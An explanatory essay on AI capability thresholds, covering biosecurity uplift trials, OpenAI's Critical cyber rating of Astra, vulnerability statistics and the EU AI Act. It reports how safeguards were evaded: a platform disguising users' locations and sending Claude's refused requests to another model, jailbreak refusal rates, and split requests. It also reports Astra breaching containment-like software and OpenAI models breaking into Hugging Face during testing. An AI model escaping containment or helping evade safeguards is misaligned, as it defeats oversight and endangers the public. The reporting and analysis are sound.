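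Access controls can also fail at a supplier. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a digital key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. It remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody obtained the weights. Better access controls may make stealing the weights more attractive, since they close off easier ways to use a model without safeguards.

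### Several contexts inside one company

The missing biological-weapons filters were a larger failure. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the affected platforms, where they gave feedback on the models' answers, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside suppliers had vetted these people, but The Next Web reports that many of the suppliers had no checks that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

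The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which Anthropic's software applied to tens of thousands of outside workers as if they were trusted staff. The setting switched off the filters and stopped the system from recording which conversations they would have flagged. Members of the public used the same models with the filters on, so a test of the models' abilities could not have revealed the difference.

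Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62. This is reassuring about what happened, but the search could have missed something, and Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers.

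Anthropic also argues that a model would have to help someone repeatedly over several weeks to contribute much to a biological weapon. Mowshowitz is less sure, because an attacker who has already solved most of the problems might need help with only one, and a single conversation could be enough for that. If only sustained help is dangerous, a company could give contractors brief unfiltered access and watch for repeated use, but if one answer might be enough, it would have to check them before their first conversation.

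## Do biological tests show what people could do with a model?

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they study safer tasks that resemble parts of the process. In the simplest studies, researchers put questions to a model. In others, people answer questions or write plans with a model's help, and in the most realistic, they do harmless laboratory experiments. So far, AI has looked most dangerous in the tests that least resemble laboratory work.

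### Questions about virology

Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would succeed about 3% of the time, so even a low score can reflect real knowledge.

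Virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while the leading model scored 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The virologists could look up anything they liked but could not use AI or ask colleagues. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of them. One of METR's researchers helped run the laboratory trial described below.

A low score on a test like this supports the inability argument. Companies relied partly on such scores until 2025, when models began to beat experts on most biology tests. According to METR, the tests could then no longer clearly show that a model lacked dangerous capabilities.

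A high score is harder to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new model's results on the questions that need no images, describes the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge. The test involves no laboratory work and doesn't compare people who have the model with people who don't.

More realistic tests have given mixed results. *LABBench2* (2026) rewrote an older biology test so that models had to find information and write their own answers, and accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than the ambiguous results scientists see every day.

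Leading models matched or beat experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combines biology with programming. In a laboratory check, a robot assembled DNA using instructions written by an OpenAI model. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that a person's lack of manual skill may matter less where robots can do the work.

### Novices with a model at a desk

A model that can answer a question helps a novice only if the novice can get the answer out of it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025.

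On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. Across all the tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

This is strong evidence of uplift in answering questions, and safeguards did little to prevent it. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. About half of the novices with AI expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers, and some probably rejected good advice.

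The size of the uplift also depended on what materials the comparison group had. In one virology task, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that explained the method, and novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (53.4% against 58.2%). This result is less reliable because the instructions left something out and the models refused some requests. Still, a model that helps mainly by finding the right paper adds little for someone who already has that paper.

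### Plans for an attack

Planning trials are closer to a threat model because participants have to connect the steps of an attack. Experts then judge whether the plan might work, but nobody carries it out.

The first well-known trials, published in early 2024, found little evidence that language models helped. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, though, RAND could have missed a moderate effect.

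OpenAI's trial had 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. These trials are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models from 2023.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it tested whether its new models helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, according to Gupta and colleagues, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues point out that trials like this were often very small, with as few as eight to ten people.

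A higher score also doesn't mean that a plan would work. In a trial that Anthropic reported in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A plan's score can rise a lot while the plan remains too flawed to make an attack much more likely.

Skilled people have also done better with newer models. In a 2026 Anthropic trial of PhD biologists, those using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1 on their plans for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet. Reviewers did not consider even the best plan fully workable.

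Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights tried to make such results easier to interpret by setting the decision rule before the trial. They recruited people with limited training, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each participant played an attacker with an assigned weapon and target and planned an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

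One group planned with the model from the start, which let the researchers measure how much it helped people create a plan. Another planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second, to measure how much it helped them improve an existing plan. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the second group's improvement may have come from the extra time.

Experts rated some of the model's instructions as good as an experienced teacher's. Yet the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. A company that based its threshold on the quality of instructions would therefore have reached a different decision from one that based it on uplift.

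### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Most of these results are uncertain, so a company needs a rule for when it doesn't know whether a model has crossed a threshold. One option is to add safeguards only if the evidence shows the model is above the threshold. Another is a "cannot rule out" rule, under which the company adds safeguards unless the evidence shows the model is below it.

Suppose the threshold is tripling novices' success rate, and a trial finds that the model doubles it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.5 times. The trial neither shows nor rules out a tripling, so a company that waits for proof adds no safeguards, while a company using the "cannot rule out" rule adds them. If a larger trial narrowed the interval to between 1.7 and 2.4, the second company could release the model without those safeguards.

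The rule affects what research a company will want to fund. If safeguards require proof of danger, a small trial suits the company because it will rarely prove anything. If safeguards are required whenever the company cannot rule out danger, an inconclusive trial leaves it paying for them, so it has a reason to fund a better one.

The case for this rule is that missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic, while unnecessary ones annoy customers and may stop biologists from doing useful work. But if models become so capable that no affordable test can show they are safe, every new model will get the safeguards, and the rule will no longer help a company distinguish between models. The rule also doesn't indicate how likely the danger is, because a company might be unable to rule it out whether its probability is 1% or 90%.

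Anthropic applied the rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as its policy at the time required. It calls the decision to add stronger safeguards "precautionary" and says the model's improving test results prompted it. The planning trial had not shown that novices could build a weapon with Opus 4, but it made it much harder to argue that they couldn't. The new restrictions on what the model would answer covered only certain weapons-related tasks, which limited the harm a false alarm could do.

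Another reason to act before there is proof, according to METR, is that developers need months to build good filters and more time to stop them from blocking harmless questions. A company that waits for a trial to confirm the danger may not have reliable filters ready when the result arrives.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects biology. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

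Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instructions for the experiments. The three main tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so those filters can't explain the result.

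Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). AI had no detectable effect on this main outcome, but too few people finished for the trial to measure the effect precisely. The results were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

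There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group took about six days less. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a higher proportion of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

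Given that range, the conclusion depends on where the threshold is set. The trial could not rule out a doubling of success at a typical task, but it would be fairly good evidence that these models, with these users, fell short of a tripling.

The trial doesn't show how many more attacks a given amount of uplift would cause. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put related questions to 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents had expected more participants to succeed, and AI to help more, than the trial found. They also associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, but it suggests that risk estimates should not assume harm increases by the same factor as uplift in a trial.

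### Why knowledge didn't become success

The same generation of models beat virologists on a test but made no clear difference to how novices performed in a laboratory. One explanation is that biology depends on hands-on skill, which people learn by practising or watching others. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, both of which are hard to explain in text.

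Participants also had trouble using the models well. Unlike experts, novices may not ask precise questions or notice wrong answers. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. More training might have helped, but people who used AI heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

The models gave a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials and that 12 of them completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate among people who had a chance of succeeding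 was therefore 41%, compared with 21% for all 56, so poor laboratory skill explains fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% could be too high for the whole group. The reanalysis still weakens the claim that practical skill was the main barrier. Choosing the right DNA is a problem a better model can solve on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

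The trial could overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker could do. Participants had a working laboratory and a list of supplies, both of which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also did each task separately and never had to complete a whole project. But they had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, while a determined group could take years, share the work and recruit someone with experience.

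The trial also became outdated quickly. Four new leading models came out while it was running, according to METR, and participants received GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end.

| Evidence | Models tested | Age in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND planning trial | Models of summer 2023 | More than three years | No significant difference between plans |
| Virology Capabilities Test | OpenAI's o3 | More than a year and a half | 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists |
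| Anthropic planning trial | Claude Opus 4 | About a year and a half | Novices' scores 2.53 times as high |
| Desk tasks, Zhang and colleagues | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models of 2025 | About a year and a half or more | Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
| Laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 | About a year and a half or more | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

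None of these results can show that the models of late 2026 are safe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that newer models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance removes one of the obstacles that held back the novices in 2025, but not the others.

METR recommends running a large laboratory trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which an AI company can afford, but it took four people more than a year of concentrated work. METR acknowledges that this schedule would work only for releases a company can reverse, which excludes models with published weights.

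### The scientists Anthropic cut off

Trials with novices are weak evidence of how much AI helps trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence about its own products.

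One is the blocked request for help with a grant application on chikungunya. The work was planned for a military research institute, which was one reason Anthropic investigated further. It found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator also set up the platform to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

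In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of filters on the stronger models, the researcher could use only two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical.

The other three cases were a grant application about how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system and two projects on toxins. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic's filters did not stop that request and let most of the toxin work through, because the company had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. Volz's *New York Times* article is titled *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but "blocked" is only partly accurate, because Anthropic banned accounts in these cases after they had already received help.

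Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same experiments could lead to vaccines or painkillers, and researchers in a secret weapons programme may not know its purpose. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

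The cases are good evidence that skilled scientists want to use leading models for research with possible military uses, and that some will hide their identity or location to do it. They don't show that AI has caused any harm. Nobody knows how quickly the same scientists would have worked without Claude, and Anthropic estimated Claude's contribution by reading conversations, without a comparison group. The company also chose unusual cases. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions of concern, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

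Such cases would be hard to use as an incident trigger. None of the five would meet a trigger that required proof of a weapons programme, but a great deal of medical research would meet one that required only research someone could misuse. The chikungunya case also shows why blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an effect, since the scientist may get the same help from another model.

Several of the scientists in these cases appeared to have laboratories, materials and practical experience, so they would not face many of the obstacles that stopped most of the novices in the Active Site trial. They could also recognise bad advice. This matters for a threshold because a model that gives novices no measurable uplift might still save such a team months of work.

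Anthropic now treats skilled users as a separate concern. It says that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It added safeguards to Opus 4 because of a different concern, about less skilled people and known weapons. The company can no longer give the same assurance about sophisticated users for its current models, so it has restricted a much wider range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5.

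Wider filters block more legitimate research, and Anthropic admits that a filter cannot reliably detect a scientist's intent. The company concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for users it has checked.

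## Do cybersecurity tests predict attacks?

Comparing test results with actual harm should be easier in cybersecurity than in biology, because researchers can let an AI model attack a real web browser on an isolated computer. Criminals also attack real systems every day, and several organisations count the software flaws used in those attacks.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or technique for using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, so no fix exists.

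### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes a model at one of them, High, as able to develop working zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The company had put Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at this level.

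A model is Critical if it can either write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use, with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra defences, such as a browser sandbox that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. A High model may already be able to break into well-defended systems, so the two levels differ largely in scale and independence.

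In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. As with biological weapons, being unable to rule out the danger was enough for the company to act. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

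On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each vulnerability, the model receives the affected program, a short description of the flaw and the official fix, and has to build an exploit. Sixteen checkpoints measure its progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

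OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw it had memorized. Memorized exploits would help a criminal attack computers that nobody has updated, but they are weak evidence that a model can break into anything new.

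OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% doesn't show how much Astra had relied on memory, because ExploitBench gives full marks if any of five attempts succeeds and the newer test may be scored more strictly. But Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on the same 20 vulnerabilities. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

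The expert-led tests are closest to the wording of the first condition. OpenAI gave Astra source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break into widely used, hardened software. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It also found several unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to give an ordinary user full control, which took up to 12 hours.

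Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on testing budgets, ran an outside evaluation. Its main test uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system that could let an attacker run commands on the server. On ten simulated multi-stage attacks, which are closer to the second Critical condition, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

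But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category. These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's own tests, perhaps because the two evaluators chose different targets, allowed different amounts of effort or meant different things by "hardened". The threshold also requires success against "many" systems, but OpenAI gives detailed results for only one browser and one operating system. Another evaluator could have kept Astra at High on the same evidence. OpenAI's decision is still reasonable for a threshold meant to prompt precautions, since waiting for Astra to break into a long list of critical systems would have left less time to prepare.

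Irregular's results also cast doubt on the common assumption in testing that a model that fails at medium tasks will also fail at hard ones. Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. An evaluator who relied on that assumption would have underestimated Astra.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it concludes that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, as it did for Astra. It considered that criminals might misuse the model and that the model might attack something without authorisation. Its worst scenarios included a program that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with losses in the billions.

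OpenAI protects against misuse mainly by limiting who can use Astra's strongest cyber functions. The general release refuses most offensive work, while approved defenders can apply for a less restricted version through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI tested both versions on tasks that defenders legitimately need to do, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a flaw is real and worth fixing.

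| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, general release | Astra, general release | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits completed | 5% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks on a defender's own systems completed | 8% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The public therefore got a more capable model that completed slightly fewer of these tasks than the one before it. Testing only the general release would have suggested that the danger had fallen. This is a good reason to measure capability without safeguards, even when the company plans to release the model with them. OpenAI acted because of the capability result, but its response depended on who the users were and what they were allowed to do.

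At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and Daybreak Blue access was to follow. Organisations can apply for their teams, individuals have to verify their identity, and both need extra account security. Approved users still face some limits. In a separate test using a wider range of cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with Daybreak Blue access.

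These restrictions matter only if criminals can't easily get around them. When OpenAI tried prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success on each try, they would succeed at least once in ten tries about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But real attempts aren't independent, and other filters might block the answer or get the account banned.

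OpenAI's automated searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker could also split a harmful job into innocent-looking requests across several accounts, or take over an approved user's account.

The second danger, Astra acting without authorisation, requires different safeguards. OpenAI tested whether Astra could break through software similar to some of the software OpenAI uses internally to run and contain AI systems. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one. OpenAI says it has further layers of security behind this software. For the public release, it added an automatic monitor that can pause or stop suspicious work, but the monitor runs alongside the model and may react only after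 a harmful action.

OpenAI published much more about what Astra can do than about why the remaining risk is acceptable. The decision relied on an internal report that the public can see only in summary. OpenAI also expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by defenders and tasks that have little to do with cybersecurity.

### Twice as many flaws, but how many more attacks?

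Security researchers record vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that part of the increase comes from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their cataloguing and adding old records.

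A newly published vulnerability is often good news, because it can mean that a defender found the flaw first. Microsoft averaged about 100 published vulnerabilities a month before June, then published 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited one of those 1,415. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports these figures from Cisco's security researchers.

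According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit held steady within 2026 at about 1.4%. At a steady share, twice as many vulnerabilities would mean twice as many exploited. The actual increase in exploited vulnerabilities was probably smaller, because the share had been 1.9% in the first half of 2025.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Applying the 1.4% share to 100,222 entries gives about 1,400 for 2026 so far, which would be an increase of nearly 60% with seven weeks of the year left. The 2026 figure is an estimate from a rounded percentage, not a published count.

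Other counts differ. Cisco's researchers found that additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37% in a year. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, more than those totals imply.

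| Measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vulnerabilities | 2026 to 13 November, and all of 2025 | Up 108% |
| Share exploited, VulnCheck | First half of 2026, and first half of 2025 | Down from 1.9% to 1.4% |
| Number exploited, estimated from VulnCheck's share | 2026 to 13 November, and all of 2025 | Up nearly 60% |
| Number exploited, US government list | One year to the next | Up 37% |
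| Number exploited, Google | January to August 2026, and all of 2025 | Up 11% in total, or about 67% per month |

Suppose a government had promised to restrict AI models if the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose by half in a year. The number estimated from VulnCheck's share would have triggered the restrictions, but the number on the US government's list would not have. If the government had used the share itself, the situation would have appeared to be improving.

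The counts differ partly because organisations look for attacks in different places. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 vulnerabilities on its decoy computers, and only 12 of these were on the US government's list. Some counts also exclude flaws from earlier years, which is why CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives a figure of 422 for 2025, less than half of 884.

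Attackers also seem to be getting faster. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an adviser at another security firm, Recorded Future, who put the average time to exploit a flaw at 24 hours, down from 72 the year before. The firms are clearly measuring different things, but both report a fall. Evidence of exploitation takes time to appear, so the flaws published in autumn 2026 will look more dangerous in later counts than they do now.

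None of these figures measures harm directly. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against a single shop or a million computers.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The same AI ability can help attackers or defenders, so its effect depends partly on how quickly people fix the flaws it finds. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced 23,019 findings through Project Glasswing. The project's public ledger listed 1,611 of them. By the time of Garrity's report on the first half of the year, only 126 had become published CVEs, and more than 150 had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total.

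A published entry doesn't prove that anyone has fixed the flaw, and some findings without one may be duplicates or false alarms. Still, the gap is so large that finding flaws no longer seems to be the slowest step. Someone has to check each finding and write a fix, and then the software's users have to install it. If an AI finds 1,000 real flaws a month and maintainers can fix 100, the backlog grows by 900 a month. An attacker with a similar model might find the same flaws.

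Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Across a larger group of 1,061 that researchers credited to AI, they had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. Given the small sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. VulnCheck calls the 1.3% figure a strong sign that AI-assisted discovery has not yet led to a wave of AI-driven attacks. The evidence is weaker than that, because the figure mainly covers flaws that defenders found. Criminals who find a flaw with AI have no reason to report it or credit the model.

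### Are the tests measuring the wrong thing?

In 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued that tests of AI models' cyber abilities miss real-world risk. A test may use artificial tasks or targets that criminals rarely attack, or it may leave out the steps after a break-in. It also can't show whether criminals will use the model at all.

The complaint that these tests use artificial tasks has become less persuasive. OpenAI has retired the exercises it used to identify High models because they had become too easy. In one of them, a model searched practice systems for hidden text. Newer tests from OpenAI and Irregular include products that people use every day. If a model finds a zero-day in one of these products during a test, the flaw is a real danger until someone fixes it.

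The tests' choice of targets is a bigger problem. In the first half of 2026, a third of newly exploited vulnerabilities were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of these were in WordPress add-ons. A criminal who can break into a neglected website may not need an exploit that defeats a hardened browser.

Google's researchers attribute most of the recent growth in exploitation to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after an update and find the flaw that was fixed. Attackers can then target people who haven't installed the update. ExploitBench tests a similar skill, since it gives the model both the flaw and the fix. But the first Critical condition requires zero-days, so a model well below that threshold could still make ordinary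 cybercrime much worse.

A break-in is often only one part of an attack. In Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra found and exploited vulnerabilities every time but evaded detection only 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If real defenders can catch intruders quickly, better exploits may increase damage less than the other scores suggest.

Criminals are adopting AI, though. Google Threat Intelligence Group (May 2026) described attackers moving from early AI-assisted operations to using generative models on an "industrial scale". A capability test can't predict how fast criminals will adopt AI.

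We can't tell from the 2026 counts whether OpenAI was right to rate Astra Critical. VulnCheck's detailed figures end in June, before the model's release, and OpenAI then restricted the abilities that worried it most. If attacks stay rare, the threshold may have been too cautious, or the restrictions may have worked. OpenAI was also concerned about disasters that could come from a single exploit, such as a self-spreading program. A yearly count of exploited flaws would barely change before the damage from such an exploit was done.

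Models can also cause harm during testing, before release. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while being tested. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model partly to prevent such harm, but it had not rated any model Critical at the time.

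## Where do laws draw the line?

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, confirmed in September 2026 that Astra met it, and decided that its own safeguards were good enough to release the model. Laws take some of these decisions away from companies. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, is the most detailed of these laws. It defines some banned practices by their harm, high-risk systems by their purpose, and the most advanced models by a mixture of computing power and capability.

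### Banned practices and high-risk uses

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Another covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 would probably ban a shopping assistant that tricks a customer into gambling away their savings, but not one that tricks them into buying a hat they don't need. Because likely harm is enough, a regulator can act before anyone is harmed.

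Other bans in the same article require no proof of harm. One of them depends on the setting in which the software is used. An employer can't use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A market researcher could use the same software on volunteers, although it would then count as a high-risk system.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new regulation added two bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

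The Act's high-risk category is its clearest context-based threshold. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Those purposes include running critical infrastructure, marking exams, choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit and helping judges. A language model is therefore high-risk if a company sells it to rank applicants, but not if the company sells it to write job advertisements. Even a fairly weak AI can be high-risk if it controls a city's water supply.

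Article 6 also has an exception based on effects. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only turns application forms into a standard format. The exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a customer buys a general writing tool and starts using it to reject job applicants, the customer takes on the provider's legal duties. This partly addresses changes in how a system is used after release, but only if the customer realises that the change matters.

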